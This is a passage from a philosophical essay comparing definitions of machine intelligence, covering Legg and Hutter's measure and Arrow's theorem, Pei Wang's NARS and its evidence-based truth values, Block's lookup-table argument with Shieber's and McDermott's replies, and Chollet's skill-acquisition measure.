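Other voting rules have problems too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the general result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that produce a consistent ranking of three or more agents from any combination of votes. The rule must rank A above B whenever every environment does, and its ordering of A and B must depend only on how the environments rank those two. With finitely many environments voting, the only rules that meet these conditions are dictatorships, in which one environment settles every comparison.

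Alexander shows why no single environment should determine how agents are ranked. For any deterministic agent in a deterministic environment, there is another agent that ignores its percepts and replays the first agent's actions. Both earn the same reward, so a dictator environment would rate them equally intelligent.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to Legg and Hutter's formula, because the formula uses the size of each reward as well as the order. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that the theorem depends heavily on knowing only rankings, and that comparable scores allow rules without a dictator. With Legg and Hutter's weights, A scores 0.116, B 0.081 and C 0.060, so the ranking is not circular.

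However, the formula depends on a reward of 0.6 meaning the same thing in every environment. Halving all the rewards in one environment leaves its ranking of the agents unchanged but halves its influence on the score, exactly as if its description were one bit longer. A measure of intelligence can therefore avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, but only if rewards share a common scale, which can't be derived from the rankings.

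Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to use infinitely many environments, since some rules then satisfy his conditions without a dictator. Alexander builds his comparisons on these rules. Mathematicians can prove that they exist, but nobody can write one down explicitly. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) cites H. Reiju Mihara's proof that this approach fails if the voting method has to be computable.

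It may also be unnecessary to handle every combination of votes. Alexander notes that how environments vote in one comparison constrains how they vote in others, though he doubts that anyone could easily exploit this. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies a similar idea to benchmarks, where the voters are metrics and the candidates are AI models. If the metrics disagree only in certain patterns, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. This is more promising for comparing a particular set of models than for a universal measure, which has to cover every possible agent.

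Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether rankings stay the same when the rules of interaction change, such as when environments are allowed to behave randomly. They found a condition that guarantees the same ranking under Alexander's voting method, then proved that some conversions between deterministic and random settings can't meet it. They could not prove that any conversion preserves Legg and Hutter's ranking, because the infinite sum and uncomputable weights made the formula too hard to work with.

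## Wang: adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources

Legg and Hutter's measure does not depend on how much time or memory an agent uses. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, considers coping with a shortage of both central to intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient ...".

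Wang gave this definition in 1995 and has kept to it. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 2026 book in Chinese, *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), he argued that traditional models of rationality all assume that an agent has enough knowledge or resources in some respect, and that minor changes can't remove this assumption. This is why he designed a new logic for his reasoning system, NARS.

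### Finite, real-time and open

Wang calls his starting point the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, or AIKR. A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it can run that procedure. Under AIKR, a system generally can't count on having either.

Wang spells this out as three demands. The system has to be finite, so its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any period. Every real machine is finite, but Wang also expects the system to manage its resources instead of just using them up. It has to work in real time, which means that new tasks can arrive at any moment, even while it is busy, and that a late answer is worth less than a prompt one. Finally, it has to be open to any task. Its input can have any content, as long as it comes in a form its sensors and language can handle. The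 system has to respond sensibly even when it is told something that contradicts its beliefs or asked to do something it has never done.

These demands apply to the system's life as a whole, which can include plenty of easy tasks. Wang says the shortage of knowledge and resources exists when the system starts work, before it knows whether it will succeed. This is a reply to the possible objection that any system that solves a problem must have had enough of both. Wang (2025) adds in *A Logical Model of Intelligence* that the shortage remains even after the system has answered, because new evidence or more time could still change the answer.

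### Why "insufficient" says more than "bounded"

A pocket calculator has a slow processor and very little memory, but these bounded resources are sufficient for the sums it accepts. Wang points out that a system could likewise satisfy Simon's idea of bounded rationality trivially, by refusing every task beyond its abilities. A system under AIKR can't do this because it doesn't choose what people ask of it.

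In Wang's view, bounded rationality requires little more of a system than that it be finite. He cites Simon's own programs as evidence. The General Problem Solver, which Simon developed with Allen Newell, searched selectively because it could not examine every possibility. But it did not work in real time or use experience to improve the rules of thumb that guided its search.

Wang thinks Russell went further than Simon, but objects that bounded optimality means selecting a program from a given set, whereas NARS has to build a procedure for each task as it goes along. This contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because Russell's set includes programs that learn, and the code of NARS is one of the programs its machine can run. Russell's designer also has to supply utilities and probabilities, which is a bigger obstacle for a system open to any task.

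*Rationality and Validity*, notes from Wang's Temple University course on general AI, classifies systems by what they assume about their knowledge and resources. A "pure-axiomatic" system has sufficient knowledge and resources, like a theorem prover whose designers ignore its running time. In a "semi-axiomatic" system, they are insufficient only in some respects. AIXI fits this description because it doesn't know its environment but has unlimited computing power. In a "non-axiomatic" system, both are insufficient in every respect. The "NA" in NARS stands for "non-axiomatic".

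### Adapting without guarantees

Someone who has seen 100 ravens, all black, may predict that the next one will be black too. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past observations can't guarantee such a prediction. It relies on the future resembling the past, and the only evidence for that is that it has done so before. All of an open system's beliefs have this problem. Under time pressure, the system also has to skip possibilities it knows are relevant, and one of them might have led to a better answer. Wang concludes that no answer under AIKR can be guaranteed to be correct or optimal.

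Some answers are still better than others. Wang's standard, which he calls relative rationality, is to do the best that present knowledge and resources allow. In practice, the system should adjust itself as if the future will be like the past, so the Paris robot still counts as adapting when it looks the wrong way in London. Judging it by the result would require knowledge it didn't have when it acted.

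The course notes defend this strategy by arguing that it works in fairly stable environments, and that no strategy works in an environment to which a system cannot adapt. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in much the same way in the 1930s. The second claim is too strong. Suppose a player has to guess whether an opponent will show heads or tails, and the opponent knows exactly how the player learns from past rounds. The opponent can then show the opposite of the player's next guess. A player who relies on past rounds will lose every round, but one who guesses by tossing a coin will win about half of them.

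Wang acknowledges that NARS is unsuitable for environments that are too chaotic or hostile. He also accepts that intelligence isn't always worth having, because a fixed skill is usually simpler and faster when the environment hardly changes. Learning from experience is most useful when the environment changes slowly enough for the system to keep up.

### The contrast with computation

In computer science, a programmer solves a problem by defining it as a function from inputs to outputs, finding an algorithm for that function, and running the algorithm on a machine. Each step can fail. Nobody has defined the function for choosing a good career. When a function is well defined, the system may not know an algorithm for it. Perfect chess has a known algorithm, but no machine has the resources to run it. Wang observes that people deal with such problems all the time, imperfectly but well enough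 to live by, and he thinks this ability is what we mean by intelligence.

In the standard mathematical model of computation, the Turing machine, each run begins in the same initial state and ends when the machine reaches a final state. Wang (2021), in *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, argues that both features are wrong for an adaptive system. A fixed initial state means the machine carries nothing over from one problem to the next, and fixed final states mean it can't accept a lower-quality answer when time is short. NARS keeps its memory between problems and has no set finishing point. It can report its best answer so far, continue working if it has time, and report a better one later.

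Wang's system runs on an ordinary computer, but its design is unusual. Programmers usually write a procedure for each type of problem, whereas Wang writes small general-purpose steps that the system combines differently for each case.

### Truth as evidence

These steps are rules of inference, and they need a notion of truth that allows for mistakes. According to *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), Wang's logic begins with an idealised version in which the system has all the knowledge and time it needs. The system has a finite set of statements, and a statement is true if it follows from that set and false if it doesn't. Wang then removes the idealisation, so that statements arrive over time, the system can revise any of them, and a statement's truth depends on how much evidence supports it.

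For the statement "ravens are black", a black raven is positive evidence, a white raven is negative evidence, and a white swan is irrelevant. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total amount, the statement has two numbers attached to it:

frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k)

Frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence is the amount of evidence the system has divided by the amount it will have after k more cases. The designer chooses the constant k, which is 1 in the examples below. If three ravens out of four have been black, f = 3/4 = 0.75 and c = 4/5 = 0.80. If the fifth raven is white, f falls to 3/5 = 0.60, but c rises to 5/6 = 0.83 because the system has seen more ravens.

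| Black ravens seen | Frequency | Confidence | Possible frequency after one more raven | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 out of 4 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 out of 5 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 60 out of 100 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.60 |

High confidence means that new evidence will not change the frequency much. Temple University's *Measurements of Uncertainty* warns that high confidence does not mean the frequency is close to a true probability. A system that has seen 1,000 ravens in one valley can be very confident and still be wrong about ravens elsewhere.

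The last column is the midpoint of the range before it. Wang calls it the expectation of a statement and calculates it as c(f − 0.5) + 0.5. NARS uses it to choose between competing answers. Temple University's *Inference Rules* includes an exercise comparing an option that has succeeded 19 times out of 20 with one that has succeeded n times out of n. With k = 1, the two options have equal expectations at n = 6, so NARS chooses the perfect record if it has at least seven successes. With k = 10, it needs at least 16. A larger k therefore makes the system more cautious about short records.

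When NARS has two separate bodies of evidence about a statement, it adds them together, an operation Wang calls revision. In a test case from *NAL-Examples* (Wang, 2012), one source supports "birds are swimmers" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8, while another opposes it with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.5. With k = 1, these confidences correspond to four favourable cases and one contrary case, so the revised belief has a frequency of 4/5 = 0.8 and a confidence of 5/6 ≈ 0.83. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, NARS labels each belief with the inputs it came from and combines only beliefs that have no inputs in common.

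### Reasoning about Tweety

NARS derives most of its beliefs from other beliefs. Each basic rule takes two statements that share a term and draws a conclusion about the other two terms. Wang illustrates this with a bird called Tweety. All the premises in the table have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, which is equivalent to nine favourable cases when k = 1.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion | Frequency | Confidence |
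|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Robins are birds; birds are animals | Robins are animals | 1 | 0.81 |
| Induction | Tweety is a robin; Tweety is yellow | Robins are yellow | 1 | 0.45 |
| Abduction | Goldfinches are yellow; Tweety is yellow | Tweety is a goldfinch | 1 | 0.45 |

For deduction, the current version of the logic multiplies the premises' values:

f = f₁ × f₂

c = f₁ × f₂ × c₁ × c₂

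Here the confidence is 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If NARS also has the premise that Tweety is a robin, it can deduce that Tweety is an animal, with a confidence of 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73. Long chains of reasoning therefore produce less stable conclusions than short ones.

Induction treats Tweety as a single example of a yellow robin. Because NARS isn't certain of either premise, the example counts as only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a case, and the confidence is 0.81/1.81 = 0.45. Even if both premises were certain, a single example could not raise the confidence above 1/2. Deduction has no such limit, which is the only difference Wang recognises between the two. Induction is invalid in traditional logic because true premises can lead to a false conclusion, but Wang considers it valid as long as the numbers correctly reflect how much support the premises provide.

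The same premises equally support the odd conclusion that yellow things are robins. Further experience will give the two conclusions different levels of support. A yellow canary, for example, is evidence against "yellow things are robins" but is irrelevant to whether robins are yellow. NARS can also generalise from Tweety to all birds, with a confidence of 0.42, or to all animals, with 0.40, without having to decide in advance which level is right.

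Suppose another source reports, with a confidence of 0.9, that Tweety is *not* an animal. NARS already has the opposite belief, with a confidence of 0.73. These confidences correspond to nine cases against and about 2.7 in favour, so revision gives "Tweety is an animal" a frequency of 2.7/11.7 = 0.23 and a confidence of 0.92. A bird that apparently isn't an animal also counts as about 0.7 of a case against the premise "birds are animals", whose frequency drops from 1 to 0.93. NARS treats no statement as an axiom, so it can revise even the facts it started with.

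### Sharing time and forgetting

NARS always has far more inferences available than it has time to make. Its memory is a network of concepts, such as "bird" and "yellow", each of which holds the beliefs and tasks that involve it. A task may be a statement to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. In each working cycle, NARS selects a concept, then a task and a belief within it, and applies every rule that fits the pair. The conclusions become new tasks.

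Every item has a priority, and NARS is more likely to select items with higher priority next. Suppose three tasks have priorities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their chances of selection are proportional to these numbers. Over 1,000 cycles, they will get about 600, 300 and 100 cycles. If an urgent task with a priority of 1 then arrives, it will get about half of the next 1,000 cycles, and the other three will continue more slowly, with about 300, 150 and 50. NARS keeps adjusting the priorities as its experience and circumstances change.

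Memory is also limited, so concepts compete for space. From the beliefs that Tweety is yellow and that Tweety is a bird, NARS can form the concept "yellow bird". Nobody can know in advance whether the concept will be useful. NARS keeps it if it helps to summarise later experience or complete tasks, and otherwise eventually forgets it. Wang thinks that attention and the association of ideas also result from this way of allocating resources, so he does not build a separate mechanism for each.

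The priorities in NARS resemble the rough estimates that Russell and Wefald used to decide which computations were worth doing. But Russell and Subramanian could calculate the best program for their mail sorter and compare others with it, while Wang offers no comparable standard. He argues that complexity theory, the analysis of running times, does not apply to processes that never repeat exactly. Only experiments can therefore show how well NARS divides its time.

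### How far this departs from probability theory

Wang says that the truth-values in NARS are not probabilities, even though they look similar. He argues that a probability is a single number, that new experience can change truth-values in ways that Bayes' rule can't capture, and that a system under AIKR can't keep its beliefs consistent with one another in the way probability theory requires.

For evidence about a single statement, the departure is very small. Suppose a statistician thinks ravens have some unknown chance of being black. A standard way to describe this uncertainty is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). Each black raven adds 1 to a, and each raven of another colour adds 1 to b. A statistician who starts from Beta(k/2, k/2) and sees w ravens, of which w⁺ are black, ends up with

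Beta(w⁺ + k/2, w − w⁺ + k/2), which has a mean of (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k)

Substituting the definitions of f and c into Wang's expectation gives

c(f − 0.5) + 0.5 = w/(w + k) × (w⁺/w − 1/2) + 1/2 = (w⁺ + k/2) / (w + k)

The two are identical. After three black ravens out of four, with k = 1, both are 3.5/5 = 0.70. The constant k acts as a number of imaginary ravens, half of them black, that the statistician assumes before seeing real ones. With k = 2, the prior treats every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely, and the formula becomes Laplace's eighteenth-century "rule of succession". Revision matches too, since the statistician would also update the distribution by adding up separate bodies of evidence.

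Wang's first argument therefore doesn't distinguish NARS from Bayesian statistics. A Beta distribution also has two parameters, and f and c determine both once k is fixed. Wang can reply that he never assumes a prior and instead derives the expectation from the range of frequencies that k more cases could produce. But a Bayesian statistician gets the same range by considering every Beta prior worth k imaginary cases, from priors where almost all the cases are black to priors where almost none are.

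The remaining difference is one of interpretation. The statistician's calculation assumes that the chance of a black raven is fixed, while Wang says that the system can't know whether any such number exists. But revision alone gives the same answers as if the chance were fixed. If a system sees 100 black ravens and then 100 white ones, both methods give an expectation of 0.5, even though the last 100 were all white. To track such changes, NARS can attach times to events, and a statistician can use a model in which the chance drifts.

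The rules of inference depart further from probability theory. Suppose 80% of a club's members are cyclists and 90% of cyclists own a helmet. These figures don't determine how many members own a helmet, because the club might attract unusually careless cyclists. NARS multiplies the two figures to get 0.72. This counts only the members who cycle, so NARS lowers its confidence in the result to allow for the rest.

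A probabilistic system has to add assumptions. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, compares NARS with Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), a system that he and his colleagues developed partly from Wang's ideas. PLN also uses the probability of each term, which here means the shares of cyclists and helmet owners in the town. If half of the town cycles and 70% of it owns a helmet, then half of those who don't cycle own one. PLN's usual formula assumes that cyclists and non-cyclists in the club own helmets at the same rates as those in the town, so it adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the members who don't cycle, to get 0.82.

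Goertzel finds that when the term probabilities are very uncertain, PLN and NARS often agree closely on the product of a conclusion's strength and its confidence. For deduction, he uses an older version of Wang's formula, which makes the products equal. Under the current version, they are equal only if both premises have a frequency of 1 or the conclusion has a frequency of 0. When the term probabilities are well known, PLN's inductive and abductive conclusions become strongly Bayesian and no longer resemble those of NARS.

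Given that goldfinches and Tweety are both yellow, NARS derives an expectation of 0.72 that Tweety is a goldfinch. If only one yellow bird in a hundred is a goldfinch, and we know nothing else about Tweety, Bayes' rule gives 0.01. NARS might already have in memory the belief that few yellow birds are goldfinches, but the abduction rule uses only its two premises. Wang notes that NARS reproduces several human biases, and defends them as inevitable under AIKR. This defence is reasonable if the system doesn't know how rare goldfinches are or has no time to find out, but much weaker if the information is already in memory and using it would take one more calculation.

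Inconsistency can also lead to guaranteed losses. Before revision, NARS has two beliefs about whether Tweety is an animal, with expectations of 0.86 and 0.05. A system that set its prices by whichever belief it happened to use could pay 80 cents for a bet worth a dollar if Tweety is an animal, then sell the same bet for 10 cents. It would lose 70 cents whether or not Tweety is an animal. Bayesians use examples like this, known as Dutch books, to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Wang answers that a finite system can't compare all its beliefs with one another, so it has to repair contradictions as it finds them. He is right about the difficulty, since even checking whether a large set of probabilities is consistent can take an impractical amount of computation. Any real Bayesian program faces the same problem, so neither kind of system can fully meet the ideal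 that the Dutch book argument describes.

Probability theory also doesn't specify which inference to make next or what to forget. Wang's system adds most here, but these additions don't contradict probability theory, since a designer could use the same priorities to decide which probabilities to update. Wang's claim to have departed from probability theory is therefore strongest for the rules that derive one belief from another, and weakest for the definitions of frequency and confidence on which those rules depend.

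### Support and a proposed amendment

In Monett and Lewis's survey, 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition, slightly above the 56% that Chen reports. Wang's formula, with k = 1, gives this result a confidence of 0.998, which means only that a few more replies would hardly change it. CPS-VO's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, a call for participants, openly invited professionals from different sectors. Volunteers may have been unusually interested in definitions, so the figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think.

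Kristinn Thórisson, an AI researcher at Reykjavik University who has written several papers with Wang, calls the definition the most important one yet proposed. In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (2020), he values it for emphasising novelty. The physical world presents too many combinations of circumstances for anyone to prepare a response to each, so an intelligent system must create new programs for itself. He thinks this explains why people often stop calling a program "AI" once it becomes familiar. Programmers built it like any other software, so it was never intelligent.

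Thórisson has a reservation about the word "adaptation". Sand adapts to the shape of a bucket, and species adapt by evolving, but neither can take on an arbitrary goal. He proposes to define intelligence as "discretionarily constrained adaptation" under insufficient knowledge and resources, where the system, or someone else, can freely add constraints on how the system adapts. For example, a person can wash the dishes without breaking them, or before noon, and can decide to finish some other job in the morning to keep the afternoon free.

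Wang's definition already excludes both examples, since sand does not process information and evolution does not happen within a single system's lifetime. A system open to any task also has to accept whatever constraints other people put on a task. The amendment does add constraints that a system invents for itself, because a system could meet all three requirements of AIKR while pursuing only tasks that others had given it.

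## Whether behaviour alone is enough

Two systems can have the same agent function but work very differently inside. If intelligence depends only on this function, they are equally intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that one could nevertheless be intelligent and the other mindless. "Psychologism" is his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

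### A machine that looks up its replies

Block argues against a definition based on Turing's test, under which a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. This capacity extends to questions that nobody happens to ask, so the definition is more demanding than a single test, which a program might pass by luck or because the judge is gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot fooled people in short conversations by picking out key words, such as "father", and returning stock questions about them.

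Suppose the test lasts an hour. People can type only so fast, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who write one sensible reply to every possible opening remark, then one to every possible response to that reply, and so on until the hour is up. To keep the replies consistent, they write what his Aunt Bertha might say. The machine stores the resulting tree, and when the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the matching branch and prints the reply.

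The argument has three premises:

1. Such a machine is logically possible.
2. It would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge could type within the hour.
3. It would not be intelligent. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

If all three are true, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. The argument also applies to robots. A robot with digital senses can receive only finitely many sequences of percepts in a given time, so programmers could in principle list an action for each one. That list would be the robot's full agent function up to the time limit.

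Block allows that an intelligent being could process information differently from a human. He imagines Martians who do so but behave like us, and thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He excludes only processing as simple as the machine's, and admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing is needed for intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not having more of it than someone else.

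### Whose intelligence it is

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Block supports it by arguing that the machine's apparent intelligence belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's moves are brilliant only because the grandmasters are in effect playing each other.

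One objection is that people write every program, so no program could have intelligence of its own. Block replies that programmers who give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems don't think of its answers themselves. A chess program can find moves that its author would never have seen.

The programmers' role can't be the whole explanation, however. Block adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. Chess provides a real example of a table whose moves nobody thought of. Complete tables exist for endings with up to seven pieces, and a program that consults them plays those endings perfectly. Another program found the moves by working backwards from checkmate through every position. If looking up a move in these tables is not intelligent, the reason must be that the process is so simple, not that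 someone else did the thinking.

### Whether the machine could exist

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block is right in principle but argues that a short test would expose his machine in practice. Each extra bit of information in a conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, and the machine's lookup table has to grow to match. English carries about one bit per character. Shieber estimates that the universe could store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is enough for conversations of fewer than 700 characters, or about 140 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute. If the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much, the table would still cover only about four minutes of conversation.

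*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) lowers the limit on how long a test a memorizing machine could pass to about 27 seconds, by including the time signals take to cross the machine's memory. A memory one mile in radius, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre, would be enough only for a test of less than 6 seconds. As Shieber writes in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

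A judge sees only a sample of conversations, and a smaller table might happen to contain them. Shieber answers this with a statistical argument. Suppose a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, and a judge picks 100 at random. The chance that the machine handles more than 75 of them is at most about 1 in 500. With 1,000 conversations, the chance that it handles more than 750 is at most about 1 in 10²⁷.

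### Whether impossibility answers the argument

Block expected this objection. He estimated roughly 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that a definition has to hold in every conceivable case, including those that physics rules out. If "intelligent" meant "able to reply sensibly", an unintelligent machine that replied sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. Block's machine does not seem to be a contradiction, even though nobody could build it.

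He is right that practical impossibility does not answer an argument about a concept. But it does answer the claim, often drawn from his argument, that a good conversation is no evidence of intelligence. In our universe, anything that converses sensibly for an hour on any topic must be doing something other than looking up complete conversations. This supports using Turing's test as evidence of intelligence, though Shieber accepts that other arguments against the test might succeed.

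A defender of the test could also add to the definition a requirement that an intelligent system reply sensibly without using a store that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block points out that this condition concerns what happens inside the system, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. Shieber agrees that the condition is internal, but shows that a judge can check it from the outside.

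### Turning a mind into a table

McDermott (2013) also calculates, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, that the table would not fit in the universe, but he mainly objects to the third premise. Suppose that an intelligent program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers sometimes speed up a program by "unrolling" a loop, replacing repeated steps with a longer list of separate instructions. McDermott describes a series of such changes that never alters the program's behaviour but eventually turns it into Block's table, a list of rules that each give the reply to one possible series of remarks. He sees no plausible point during these changes at which the program would stop being intelligent.

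The argument is not decisive, because small steps can add up to a large difference. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all of them does. Another problem is that a computer has to fill the table by working out in advance what the model would say in every conversation, and if the model thinks, it does its thinking then. McDermott rejects a table that actors fill in by playing Aunt Bertha, since the machine would only transmit their thoughts after a delay. He regards his own transformations as mindless, but the same reasoning seems to apply to a table that records the thoughts of a program.

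McDermott is more convincing when he warns against imagining the machine as a person who looks up answers without understanding them. All computers look up instructions in tables, so finding a lookup inside a system does not show that the whole system lacks intelligence.

### Where the three definitions stand

Russell rates a program by the agent function it produces, so how the program works matters only because it affects what the agent does and when. Block's table could never be the best program for a real machine, because no machine could store it, but a program that consults the chess tables could be the best one for playing endings. Russell's standard depends on the machine as well as the mapping, since the same agent function may be the best a slow machine could produce but not the best a fast one could.

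Legg and Hutter place no restriction on an agent's internal workings or memory size, and a lookup table can score very high on their measure. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, so the reward left to earn after cycle m shrinks towards zero as m grows. A finite table that copies AIXI's actions for m cycles and then does nothing loses only the later rewards, so a long enough table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score.

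Someone who agrees with Block about the toaster can still use either standard to measure how well an agent decides or performs, because Block was asking a different question, whether the agent thinks at all.

Wang's position is harder to classify. His formula A = F(P) includes only percepts and actions, so it can't distinguish a learner from a table that copies its behaviour. A table for the road-crossing robot's first ten crossings needs 1,023 rows, one for each series of cars the robot might have met before a crossing. A robot that uses this table will look in the same direction as the learning robot after every series, although its designer chose all its responses before it met any traffic.

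Wang notes that people don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by checking every possibility, even when this works perfectly. He uses this observation to argue against definitions that equate intelligence with the ability to solve problems. His own definition requires a system to cope with insufficient knowledge and resources, which excludes the table. Unlike the learner, the table can't handle the eleventh crossing, because it has no row for it.

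A designer could respond with a table long enough to cover the robot's whole lifetime. The two robots would then always behave identically, and Wang could distinguish them only by what each knew and how it used its resources. His definition is therefore psychologistic in Block's sense, while Russell's and Legg and Hutter's are not.

### Success and attempt

Wang cares about how behaviour arises, which is also why he gives success so little weight and counts the Paris robot as adapting even when it looks the wrong way in London. In their reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Matthew Crosby and Henry Shevlin agree that coping with insufficient knowledge and resources is a key sign of intelligence, but they think his definition risks leaving out two kinds of intelligent system.

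A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely runs short of knowledge or resources. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of its light, and a running record of their speed and direction. Crosby and Shevlin consider this navigation intelligent even though a bee seldom lacks what it needs to find its way. They acknowledge Wang's point that a system can lack knowledge and resources overall without lacking them for every task, but they can imagine an expert with ample knowledge in every domain.

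A "Fragile Genius" does something difficult superbly but copes badly with uncertainty. Crosby and Shevlin's example is a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably find food or clothing. They think most people are fragile geniuses, since few of us could feed or shelter ourselves without modern society.

The composer is a weak counterexample. No known procedure guarantees a great symphony, so composing one means working with insufficient knowledge. The expert is a stronger counterexample, but it matters where its knowledge came from. If the expert learned its knowledge, it was intelligent by Wang's definition while it was learning, and may now be only skilled. If evolution or a designer provided the knowledge, the expert resembles Block's machine, and Wang would call its ability instinct or computation. Bees are a mixture, because they inherit their senses but learn the landmarks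 around their own hive.

Crosby and Shevlin also have a practical reason for giving success more weight. Progress towards intelligence is hard to measure, so researchers tend to choose tasks where success is clear. But a high score doesn't show whether a system worked out its answers, memorised them or was lucky.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

François Chollet tries to solve this problem by defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that designers can "buy" skill at a task by building in knowledge or providing unlimited practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, the central ratio in his measure is

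difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The numerator measures how far a task goes beyond what the system has practised. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. Their final matches may look identical, but Chollet's measure ranks the first higher. A program that starts with complete tables for chess endings would score poorly on this measure when playing them, because it already has all the answers.

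Success is therefore necessary for a high score on Chollet's measure, but not sufficient. A robot that made sensible adjustments but never got better at crossing roads would gain no credit, though it could still be intelligent by Wang's definition. Chollet's measure also depends on more than behaviour, because calculating it requires knowing what the system contained at the start. A learner and a lookup table that gave all the same responses would get different scores. This captures much of the distinction Block wanted to draw, although it is hard to measure how much a real system already knows about a task.

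### Disagreements about facts and about words

A dispute is probably about words if it would continue even when both sides knew everything about how a system worked and what it would do. Wang could agree with Crosby and Shevlin about every detail of how bees navigate and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent. The same is true of the robot that looks the wrong way. Which usage is better depends on what the word is being used for. Someone buying a robot wants to know whether it will get across the road, but a safe crossing might have been luck, so someone designing a learner wants to know whether it used its experience well.

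Whether Block's table could exist and how often well-grounded adjustments succeed are both questions of fact. Such adjustments usually succeed in a stable environment, so the same systems should often do well under a definition based on success and one based on adaptation. The two definitions' results will differ more when past experience is misleading.

Block denies that he is just proposing a new meaning for "intelligent". He appeals to Hilary Putnam's account of natural kind words, such as "gold". A chemist who rejects fool's gold, which looks like gold, has not changed what "gold" means. Similarly, a machine could pass every outward test and turn out not to be intelligent. The comparison is weakened by the fact that all gold is the same element, whereas Block's Martians suggest that intelligence does not depend on any single kind of processing. If so, the case against the table rests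 on a judgement that its processing is too simple. McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears the argument shares this judgement, so a definition that excludes the table is closer to common usage. That is a reason to prefer such a definition, but it does not show that Russell, Legg or Hutter is mistaken about any fact.

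## Whether limits on time and memory belong in the definition

No machine could store Block's table, so in practice limited memory rules it out under any definition. That doesn't settle whether the definition itself should mention limits on memory and time. Legg and Hutter leave them out, Russell includes them through the machine that runs the agent's program, and Wang requires an intelligent system to work with insufficient resources.

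Suppose two chess computers run the same program, but one is faster. The program checks every possible sequence of five half-moves (single turns by one player) and picks the most promising move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the program has to check 35⁵, or about 53 million, sequences. The fast computer checks a million a second and moves in under a minute, while the slow one checks a thousand a second and needs almost 15 hours. Given unlimited time, they would always choose the same moves. In a tournament that allows three minutes a move, the slow computer can look only three half-moves ahead and will usually lose to the fast one.

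### Chess without a clock

Wang quotes Legg and Hutter's view that adding resource limits to a definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that we don't normally judge something's intelligence by the resources it uses.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter argue against putting limits on time and memory in the definition. They discuss a definition by W. D. Smith that scores agents only on problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They argue that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems as well, those agents would surely be more intelligent, so a definition shouldn't exclude such problems in advance. They make the same objection to definitions that require efficiency.

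This is a good argument against any definition that would give the slow computer a lower score once it got a faster processor. It is weaker against Wang's definition. Even after an upgrade, a system open to any task will meet some that are too hard for it, so its resources remain insufficient. Only an infinitely fast machine would always have enough time, and it could still lack knowledge.

The argument for calling limits "superfluous" in the definition is that they already affect what a system achieves. This is right for memory. A player that has forgotten the opening of a game may act differently from one that remembers it. If it does, the two have different agent functions, and any reward lost through forgetting already lowers the score.

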